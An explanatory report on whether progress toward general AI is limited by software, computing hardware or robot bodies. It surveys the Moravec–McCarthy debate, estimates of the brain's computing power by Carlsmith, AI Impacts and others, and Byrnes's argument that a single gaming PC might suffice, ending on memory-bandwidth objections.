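# Software and hardware as separate limits on AI: what general intelligence needs from computers and from robot bodies

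## What does it mean to say that AI is limited by software or by hardware?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as using language, solving problems, planning and recognising what is in front of them. Some researchers aim for general intelligence, meaning competence across roughly the range of tasks a person can learn. A machine can fall short of that for several reasons, and people who blame "the hardware" or "the software" do not always mean the same thing by those words.

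Software, computing hardware and body hardware can each limit AI. Software means the algorithms, trained models and training methods that decide what a machine does. Computing hardware means the chips, memory and networks that run the software. Body hardware means the motors, joints, hands, sensors, batteries and frame with which a machine acts on the physical world. Ordinary English uses "hardware" for both chips and bodies, which obscures the fact that a data centre full of fast chips cannot pick up a cup without a body.

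### Bottlenecks

Suppose a parcel-sorting robot has a computer that can plan 20 grasps a minute and an arm that can carry out only 6, so it sorts 6 parcels a minute. Doubling the computer's speed would not change that rate, but doubling the arm's speed would raise it to 12. The arm is the bottleneck, meaning the input that currently limits the result, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. If the arm could carry out more than 20 grasps a minute, the computer would become the bottleneck, and better motors would not make the robot sort any faster.

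Real inputs seldom combine so rigidly. A faster computer might find grasps that suit the arm better, so doubling the computer's speed would let the arm handle a parcel or two more. *Hardware and software* (2024), a paper on economic growth, makes a similar but looser claim that all production needs some physical action and some code to direct it, and that the two are "essential and complementary". In that paper, "hardware" means brawn, or whatever performs the action, so its two terms are closest to what this report calls software and body hardware.

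### Three ways to fall short

The mathematician Alan Turing described a case in which AI was limited mainly by software. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought that the problem of making a machine play well was "mainly one of programming". He expected a store of about a billion binary digits to be enough, and a store a hundredth of that size was already practicable. He also thought that the machines probably didn't need to be any faster. But nobody knew what to put in the store. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years (about a billion digits in total), provided that they never had to throw any of it away.

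The opposite case is a working program on a machine that is too slow. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make computers see, using a PDP-10 mainframe. One of the simplest steps in computer vision is to subtract from each point of a picture the average of the points around it. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that even carefully hand-optimized code for this step would take at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points, and 160 seconds on a picture of a million points. A robot that steers by camera needs many such steps on every picture, and several pictures a second. Writing the program required no new discovery, but the computer ran it far too slowly to steer a robot.

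Sometimes it is harder to tell whether hardware or software is the limit. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) observed that any problem whose answers a machine can check can be solved crudely by trying every possible answer in order. If an answer consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10^30 candidates, and a computer that checks a billion of them a second needs some 40 trillion years. This could be called a hardware limit, since faster chips would shorten the search. But each additional choice doubles the work, so a few more choices would cancel out the gain from faster chips, and the only solution worth looking for is a better algorithm.

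A capable program can be limited by having no body. Turing noticed this too. He wanted to teach a machine somewhat as one teaches a child, but remarked that a machine without legs could not be asked to go out and fill the coal scuttle. The orders that a limbless machine can obey are bound to be rather intellectual. Likewise, a program that can explain faultlessly how to change a tyre cannot change one without hands, and neither better software nor a faster chip would remove that limit.

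### Measuring computing, and using it twice

The usual unit for computing hardware is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. Moravec and other earlier writers instead use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The two units are not interchangeable, since many instructions do no arithmetic.

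An AI system uses computing hardware first for training, which produces a model by learning from data, and then for inference, which runs the finished model. Turing made a similar division when he looked for a faster method than having sixty programmers work for fifty years. He proposed writing a simple "child" program and then educating it.

Training a model can take far more computation than running it. For example, a hypothetical model might need 10^24 FLOP for its training and 10^13 FLOP to produce each word. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s could run this model at 100 words a second, faster than anyone reads, but would need a billion seconds, about 32 years, to train it. Computers may therefore be too weak to train a system even when they are powerful enough to run it, so anyone who says that computers are too weak should specify which task they mean.

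### Programs or raw power?

Turing left the body out of his game on purpose. He liked the game because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the choice to an earlier paper of Turing's, from 1948. There Turing granted that building a machine with a body was probably the "sure" route to a thinking machine, but he judged it too slow and impractical, and proposed to see what a "brain" could do more or less without one. He suggested games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games, translation and mathematics, Brooks notes, then made up a large part of the field's work in its first decade. (Some researchers deny that mind and body come apart like this at all.)

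With the body set aside, the argument was about programs and computers. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues agreed with Turing. They acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

Moravec, who was John McCarthy's student, disagreed. He found that computers were far less powerful than animal nervous systems and blamed that gap for the field's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to flight, where an aircraft with a weak engine needs nearly perfect wings, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings once the aircraft is flying. He also held that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines that could run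 them.

McCarthy's answer, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), calls that last claim "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. He conceded that the shortest path might well include the extra power.

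He remarked that, by Moravec's figures, the brute-force method should need only about 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process a million-point picture completely. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If the method existed and was merely slow, Moravec could leave it running and show people the result. Running a program slowly, or on a small case, to see whether it works is a good test of any claim that only computing hardware is lacking.

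McCarthy's claim that existing computers are fast enough can be proved only by writing the program, and no number of failed attempts would refute it. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still believed that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

Moravec also made an argument that McCarthy's test does not address. Researchers find programs largely by trial and error, and on a slow machine they can try very little. More computing power would let them compare methods that had been impractical, and the results would suggest better ones. If that is right, a shortage of computing hardware can be mistaken for a shortage of ideas.

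Moravec's later evidence was historical. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the computers available to a typical AI project stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers bought ever cheaper machines as prices fell. In the 1990s the power of those machines rose past 100 MIPS, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. He attributed progress in chess to a few good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) concluded from such cases that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

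The economist Robin Hanson questioned the sample in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought processor speed held these fields back. They worked instead on problems where the obstacle seemed to be the program's lack of knowledge. Progress that tracks hardware in the first group is therefore weak evidence about the second. The objection is fair, and Moravec partly accepted it. He agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received a colossal amount of computing power. He maintained only that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" in the circumstances of the time.

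He then illustrated the concession with a toy model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation. The price of computing halves every year, and full AI needs a machine a million times as powerful as the first year's workstation. A thousand researchers with a workstation each will have adequate machines in year 20, since twenty doublings make about a million. Cutting the staff to ten and giving each a $10 million supercomputer brings that forward to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then to have the program ready.

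### Trading one against the other

In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the two limits comparable by defining both relative to the human brain. Human-level hardware performs as many computations as a human brain at no greater cost. Human-level software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any behaviour that a human can produce. Together, they would provide human-level AI at the cost of a human.

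Neither human-level hardware nor human-level software is strictly necessary, because if one is better than human level the other can be worse. Let *h* be the amount of computation a dollar buys, as a multiple of the human-level figure, and let *s* be the efficiency of the software, as a multiple of the brain's. The machine matches a person at a person's cost whenever *h* × *s* is at least 1. Software that needs ten times as much computation as the brain (*s* = 0.1) is good enough if computing is ten times cheaper than human level (*h* = 10). Software a hundred times as efficient as the brain would need only a hundredth of the hardware.

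Programmers often trade computing power for ease of programming. Moravec estimated that he would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers to do the same work if he had written his vision program in interpreted Lisp, which is easier to write but slower to run. McCarthy complained that chess programs made a similar trade on a large scale, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding".

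Hardware cannot make up for missing software when *s* is zero. AI Impacts' definition of the software covers *any* behaviour that a human can produce, and if no known program produces some behaviour at any speed, cheap computing does not help. McCarthy made this point about the billionfold increase. How often it applies depends on facts about the brain that nobody knew. Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, described two extremes. The brain might run on easy algorithmic ideas, in which case something like human-level AI would appear almost as soon as a large project could afford enough hardware, or having that much hardware might be basically irrelevant. In the second case, hardware could accumulate long before anyone knows how to use it, which writers on AI call a hardware overhang.

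### Why a body does not trade in the same way

AI Impacts' definitions compare a machine with a human brain and include no term for a body. We cannot simply add the body to the formula as a third factor, because the trade-off between software and computing hardware depends on a special property of computers, which Turing called universality. A digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other digital computer, so, "considerations of speed apart", one machine can do every kind of computing. A slower computer therefore only takes longer. Given 160 seconds, Moravec's PDP-10 would have produced the same filtered picture as a machine a thousand times faster. Moravec later added that when a task changes, a general-purpose computer needs only a new program, whereas a specialised one needs replacing.

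Given enough time and memory, a slow computer can run any program that a faster one can, but robot bodies have no equivalent ability. An arm whose motors can hold up only 5 kilograms can't hold up 20 by taking longer, and software can't imitate a hand's missing finger.

Good software can partly compensate for a poor robot body. It can find a different grip, brace an object against the table, or judge from a camera image how much a soft fruit is giving under pressure. But some tasks have no such workaround. A robot feeling for keys at the bottom of a bag can't use its camera, and if its fingertips have no sensors, the software has no pressure measurements to work with.

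This limit is easy to overlook because people do the physical work for most computers. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec observed that an ordinary computer can leave the awkward parts of a job to people, such as getting data from the physical world or acting on the results. A computer's user can type in the measurements and later carry the box upstairs, but a robot has to do both itself.

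## How much computing does human-level intelligence need?

AI Impacts' definition of human-level hardware compares a computer with a human brain, so researchers have to estimate how much computing would do the brain's work. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates that range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, a factor of 10^16. Most of that spread comes from a few assumptions about how much of the brain a program would have to copy.

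### Why measure against the brain?

However intelligence is defined, a human brain does whatever human-level intelligence requires, so an amount of computing that can reproduce everything the brain contributes to a person's performance is enough. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) applied this reasoning in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge like it. Counting the old bridge's bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but not that 90,000 are too few, because the builders may have used more than they needed. Similarly, a count of the brain's activity gives a sufficient amount of computing, but the minimum may be much lower.

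Nobody can say how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge without first saying what the bricks have to achieve. Carlsmith thinks talk of the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s has the same problem, as does AI Impacts' definition. He therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to turn the same inputs a brain receives into equally good outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. The program need not work like a brain, and its success would not settle whether it was conscious. For tasks that need a body, Carlsmith counts only the brain's part of the work.

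He makes two simplifying assumptions. One is that a powerful enough computer can in principle do any cognitive task that a brain can, which most scientists accept and a few dispute. The other is that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy, which is often untrue of real computers.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's 1998 estimate starts from a piece of nervous tissue whose job he thought programs could already do. The retina, a thin layer at the back of the eye, sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

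1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 million instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and arrived at 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions a second). Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical relation between the two ratings in past computers.

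Both steps of Moravec's estimate are open to doubt. Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is absent and adapt to different lighting, so 100 instructions per fibre may be too few. Moravec scaled up by volume, but other measures are possible. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied his retina figure by 1,000 and given only a million MIPS. Carlsmith considers scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and finds factors from 10^3 to 10^6. Applied to Moravec's figure for the retina, these give 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

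Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the speed of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but no one had measured that fraction. If the brain's computing power were a billion MIPS, a fraction of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check supports his estimate only weakly.

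Moravec's figure works out to about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce the brain's performance. A neuron fires brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which travel along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. When a spike arrives, it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the strength of this effect is the synapse's weight. Processes inside a cell can affect performance only through the signals the cell sends out, so Carlsmith models the signals and leaves out most of the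 chemistry.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOP in case this model is too simple, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He separately allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires, which also comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s across 10^11 neurons.

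Many earlier writers used the same multiplication but assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith's lower rate is based mainly on how much energy the brain uses. In a 2003 study, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie concluded that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, which may be why recordings suggested higher rates. The energy argument is good evidence against 100 spikes a second, because Lennie's figure would have to be too low by a factor of more than 50.

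The estimate also has to include the computation needed for learning, which changes the weights and makes and removes synapses. Carlsmith calls this a significant source of uncertainty, but he expects it to fit within the same range, partly because many of these changes happen slowly. He expects the brain's other signals, such as electric fields and chemicals that spread widely between cells, to add little computation, because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, or less clearly important to performance.

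### Cross-checks from function, energy and communication

Carlsmith's functional method generalises Moravec's approach by taking a part of the brain whose work an artificial system can already approximate and scaling up the computing it needs to the whole brain. Recent deep neural networks (programs built from layers of simple units with learned connections) predict the firing of the retinal cells that feed the optic nerve. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, such a network for a whole retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaled up, this gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence, because nobody has shown that a program needs that much computing to do the retina's job.

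Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to match human recognition fully. His middle guesses, in the summary for Open Philanthropy, are 1% of the visual cortex (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain) and a hundred times as much computing. That makes 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by those shares of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Across all his guesses, the range is 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls the guesses "very made-up", and they are at most weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

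The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer running on the same power at the same temperature cannot exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the limit nearer 10^21 for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. A computer could in principle need more than this to match the brain, because the brain's operations need not erase bits as a chip's do. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the real requirement is far lower.

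The communication method is based on the traffic between the brain's parts. Large computers often use more resources to move data than to calculate, and the brain too uses much of its energy to send signals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) measures this traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer stores a huge random network of points and links, then follows the links outward from a starting point. Its score is the number of links, or edges, it follows each second. For the brain, AI Impacts treats neurons as points and synapses as links, and counts each spike at a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

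AI Impacts then found that eight supercomputers performed between 500 and 600 FLOP for every link they could follow. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' TEPS estimate and Carlsmith's estimate both count spikes arriving at synapses, and Carlsmith drew on AI Impacts for his firing rate. The TEPS estimate is therefore less independent of his than AI Impacts implies when it values the figure as a relatively independent complement to estimates based on computation. The results differ because Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arriving spike, while AI Impacts' conversion allows more than 500. The larger number is based on how engineers balance a supercomputer, and AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains have a similar balance. A looser comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, gives a lower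 figure. He judged the brain's communication capacity comparable or inferior to that of a single graphics chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

### Simulating the brain in detail

The highest figures come mostly from people who want to copy more of the brain's machinery. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed software copy of a brain. They estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. AI Impacts reports estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible.

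At the first of these levels, the software updates each of 10^15 connections a thousand times a second, at 10 FLOP an update. These factors multiply to 10^19 FLOP per second, but the published total is 10^18, which Carlsmith notes doesn't seem to fit the method. The next level divides the neurons into 10^15 small compartments and calculates the electrical state of each one 10,000 times a second, at 1,000 FLOP a step. The level that requires 10^25 FLOP per second also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments. The roadmap continues down to individual molecules, which require 10^43.

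An emulation at one of these levels might well match a person's performance. But each higher level reproduces more of the brain, and a program that only has to perform as well as a person may not need any of the added detail.

| Estimate | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Assumption that drives the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | about 3 × 10^13, as Grace converts it | Each optic nerve fibre needs only 100 instructions per detection; work scales with volume |
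| Carlsmith, mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 | Neurons fire at most about once a second; each arriving spike costs 1 to 100 FLOP |
| Carlsmith, deep networks of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | The retina's job really needs networks as large as those that predict its firing |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Guesses about the brain's share of image recognition and the network's shortfall |
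| Carlsmith, physical limit | at most about 7 × 10^21 | Each FLOP erases one bit, on 20 watts |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Each arriving spike costs 500 to 600 FLOP, as in supercomputers |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | Software updates every connection 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state of cells | 10^22 | Software must follow the voltage in small parts of each neuron |
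| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | Software must also follow the chemicals inside cells |

Taking the methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgments by someone who is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Agreement among the older estimates adds little support, since most of them multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and would all be wrong if that method were wrong.

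Human-level intelligence needs memory as well as arithmetic. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes, and AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) puts a brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes. Memory can run out first. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he couldn't store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

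### Could a synapse do more than one operation?

Much of the mechanistic estimate depends on treating a spike's effect as a single addition. Real synapses are more complicated, because chance partly determines whether a spike releases any chemical, and the effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates 40 FLOP per spike for that rise and fade alone, which Carlsmith's allowance of 100 FLOP covers.

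It doesn't cover the possibility that the branches through which a neuron receives signals do complex computing of their own. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. Carlsmith estimates that giving every neuron in the brain a network like theirs could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The bridge argument applies here too, because their network shows how much computing is enough to imitate a neuron, but a smaller program might also do it. It is also unclear whether a program must imitate each neuron so closely to do what the brain does.

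Nobody could settle the matter by testing models on a whole nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation of the worm behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. With so little data, experts' answers depend largely on where they start. Some start with a simple model and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that anything can be left out.

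The slow pace of conscious thought doesn't lower the estimates in FLOP/s. ZME Science describes a review of a century of experiments by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, which found that conscious thought and action run at only about 10 bits a second. This rate measures the information in people's choices, and the computing behind a choice can be far greater. For example, picking one of 32 legal chess moves conveys 5 bits, however many positions the player examined first.

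### What about evolution's search?

A count of the brain's activity leaves out the search that produced the brain's organisation. Evolution did that search over an immense number of animals. AI developers also have to find their software, and in machine learning they do much of this by training. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

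A person's own learning seems to need comparatively little computation. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain running for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, would use 10^24 FLOP. But the brain starts with an inherited design. Moravec observed that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons, and concluded that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then shapes. The inherited design may therefore be fairly short, though even a short design can be very hard to find by trial and error.

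The objection doesn't affect Carlsmith's figure, because he estimates the computing needed to run a finished system and says that creating one could be far harder. But it does weaken predictions that human-level AI will arrive as soon as computers reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Would a different algorithm need less, or more?

A different algorithm could need far less computing than the brain's activity suggests. The brain had to fit in a skull, grow from a single cell and run on 20 watts, and it could evolve only through changes to earlier brains. Neurons are also noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be wasteful. Arithmetic is an extreme case. Moravec rates the brain at 100 million MIPS, but rates people's general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS. An estimate of the computing needed for arithmetic based on the whole brain would therefore be too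 high by a factor of at least 10^14.

Arithmetic may be unrepresentative, because brains did not evolve to do long division. Christiano expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a machine that can do everything a person can would need nearly as much computing as the brain-based estimates suggest, even with very good software. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. He finds the reasons for expecting a lower requirement stronger than the reasons for expecting a higher one, but adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

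Even if Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, the first program to match a person might need a thousand or a million times as much computing. The figure means that some program could match a person with that much computing, but researchers may find a far less efficient program long before they find that one.

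## Could a general-intelligence algorithm run on computers that already exist?

Carlsmith's main estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a range that runs from a home computer to a rack of specialised AI chips. Existing computers can certainly perform that much arithmetic. It is less certain how small a computer would suffice and whether its memory would be fast enough. Training the program is a separate task that may take much more computation.

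### From a gaming computer to a data centre

Two figures below the top of Carlsmith's range are also useful for the comparison: 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and 10^14, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends.

The smallest computer worth considering is a gaming PC. Its graphics card performs thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks as well as games. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the best such card at the start of 2023, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and its successor, the RTX 5090, performs about 10^14. A typical AI server holds eight larger chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s.

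Nvidia also sells racks of 72 newer chips, connected closely enough to work as one computer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research group that tracks computing for AI, lists one of these racks, the GB200 NVL72, at 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. On the more precise 16-bit numbers behind the H100's figure, the rack performs about a quarter of that. (Nvidia has recently started shipping a newer generation, Rubin, as Epoch AI notes.)

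At the largest scale, Epoch AI lists a data centre that had the computing power of 300,000 H100 chips in June 2025. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would reach roughly 1.5 million H100s by late 2026.

| Computer | Peak FLOP/s | Memory on the chips | Multiple of 10^14 | Multiple of 10^15 | Multiple of 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
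| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | about 10^14 | 32 GB | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Server with eight H100s | about 8 × 10^15 | 640 GB | 80 | 8 | 0.08 |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | about 1.8 × 10^17 | 13.4 TB | 1,800 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Data centre equal to 300,000 H100s | about 3 × 10^20 | about 24,000 TB | 3 million | 300,000 | 3,000 |

Chips seldom reach their peak rates. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs of a language model, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Even at 65%, one rack performs more than 10^17 FLOP/s. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, a single rack could run a finished program with a computing requirement anywhere in Carlsmith's main range. Only the detailed simulations of brain cells, at 10^22 FLOP/s and above, would need more than any one data centre could provide.

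### The case for one gaming computer

Byrnes argued in early 2023 that a PC with an RTX 4090 would probably be enough to run a general-intelligence algorithm. The program had to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann and think at human speed. Byrnes allowed programmers about three years to work on it after the knowledge of how to build such a program had spread. He put the chance that the 4090 would be enough at 75%, and gave 85% to the weaker claim that a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such a program at a fifth of human speed or better.

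Byrnes's argument about arithmetic starts from Carlsmith's estimate that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. Byrnes thought the evidence favoured 10^14 over 10^15, so he lowered the top of the range to 10^14. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each arriving spike, and Byrnes was comfortable with 1. The result is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to what the card performs.

He defended the single FLOP by comparing a neuron to a transistor. Predicting every measurable property of a transistor requires a model with dozens of adjustable parameters, but in a digital chip the transistor acts as a switch, which can be modeled very simply. Similarly, a neuron could have equally complicated biology but play a simple part in the computation.

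Byrnes also thought that a sensible program wouldn't simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guessed that programming the brain's learning methods directly would reduce the computation by a factor of about 100, and admitted that he offered no justification for the number. His bound of 10^14 doesn't depend on this saving, which he treats as a safety margin. If each spike needs 100 FLOP, the extra computation cancels the saving and his estimate returns to 10^14.

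Other people expected AI to need much more computing power. At the time, the median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspected that the forecasters were assuming no important improvements in algorithms.

### How much does a brain store?

A program also has to fit into memory. Byrnes estimated how much the brain's cortex, its outer layer, would need by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and that it held about 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology as any one person. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He assumed this knowledge occupies about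 a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would need about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second would accumulate 10 gigabytes in 25 years. That seemed to him, if anything, too much.

Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes found this believable because synapses perform calculations as well as store information. A brain that uses one fact in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses for it. Similarly, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn for itself how to detect edges, whereas a program can store the method once and apply it everywhere.

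An RTX 4090 reads about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it could read through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. People don't seem to search everything they know at every thought. They often need a reminder from a friend before they recall something, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text would take up about 3 gigabytes when compressed, and possibly much more, so he raised his limit for the brain from 10 gigabytes to 100. He also had not distinguished the useful information in a memory from the capacity it needs while learning. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, until it has enough evidence to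 choose among them.

He kept his probabilities, saying his other guesses had left enough margin for error. But 100 gigabytes doesn't fit in the 24 gigabytes of an RTX 4090, or in the 32 of an RTX 5090. A PC could keep the rest in its main memory, but reading from there is more than ten times slower than reading from the graphics card's own memory. The first correction therefore weakens the claim about one gaming PC more than he allowed for by keeping his 75%, unless the true figure is well below the new limit.

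### The dispute over memory and sparsity

Readers who replied to Byrnes online mostly accepted his count of spikes but disputed his memory estimate. A chip has to fetch a stored number from memory before using it, and a modern graphics card can do hundreds of calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. AI companies work around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip fetches each number once and uses it for all of them, but a PC running a single mind can't do this.

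Suppose that a program stores one byte for each of 10^14 synapses and reads each byte once a second. It needs

10^14 synapses × 1 byte × 1 reading a second = 10^14 bytes a second.

An RTX 4090 supplies about 10^12, so the job takes about 100 cards, even though one card can nearly do the arithmetic.

Storage is an even tighter limit. The same 10^14 bytes are 100 terabytes, and a hundred cards with 24 gigabytes each hold only 2.4 terabytes, so storing all of it would take more than 4,000 cards. One reader, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, made a similar calculation with 68 terabytes and larger cards. He estimated that 960 data-centre cards would cost $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with supporting equipment, and said an AI company could easily afford that.

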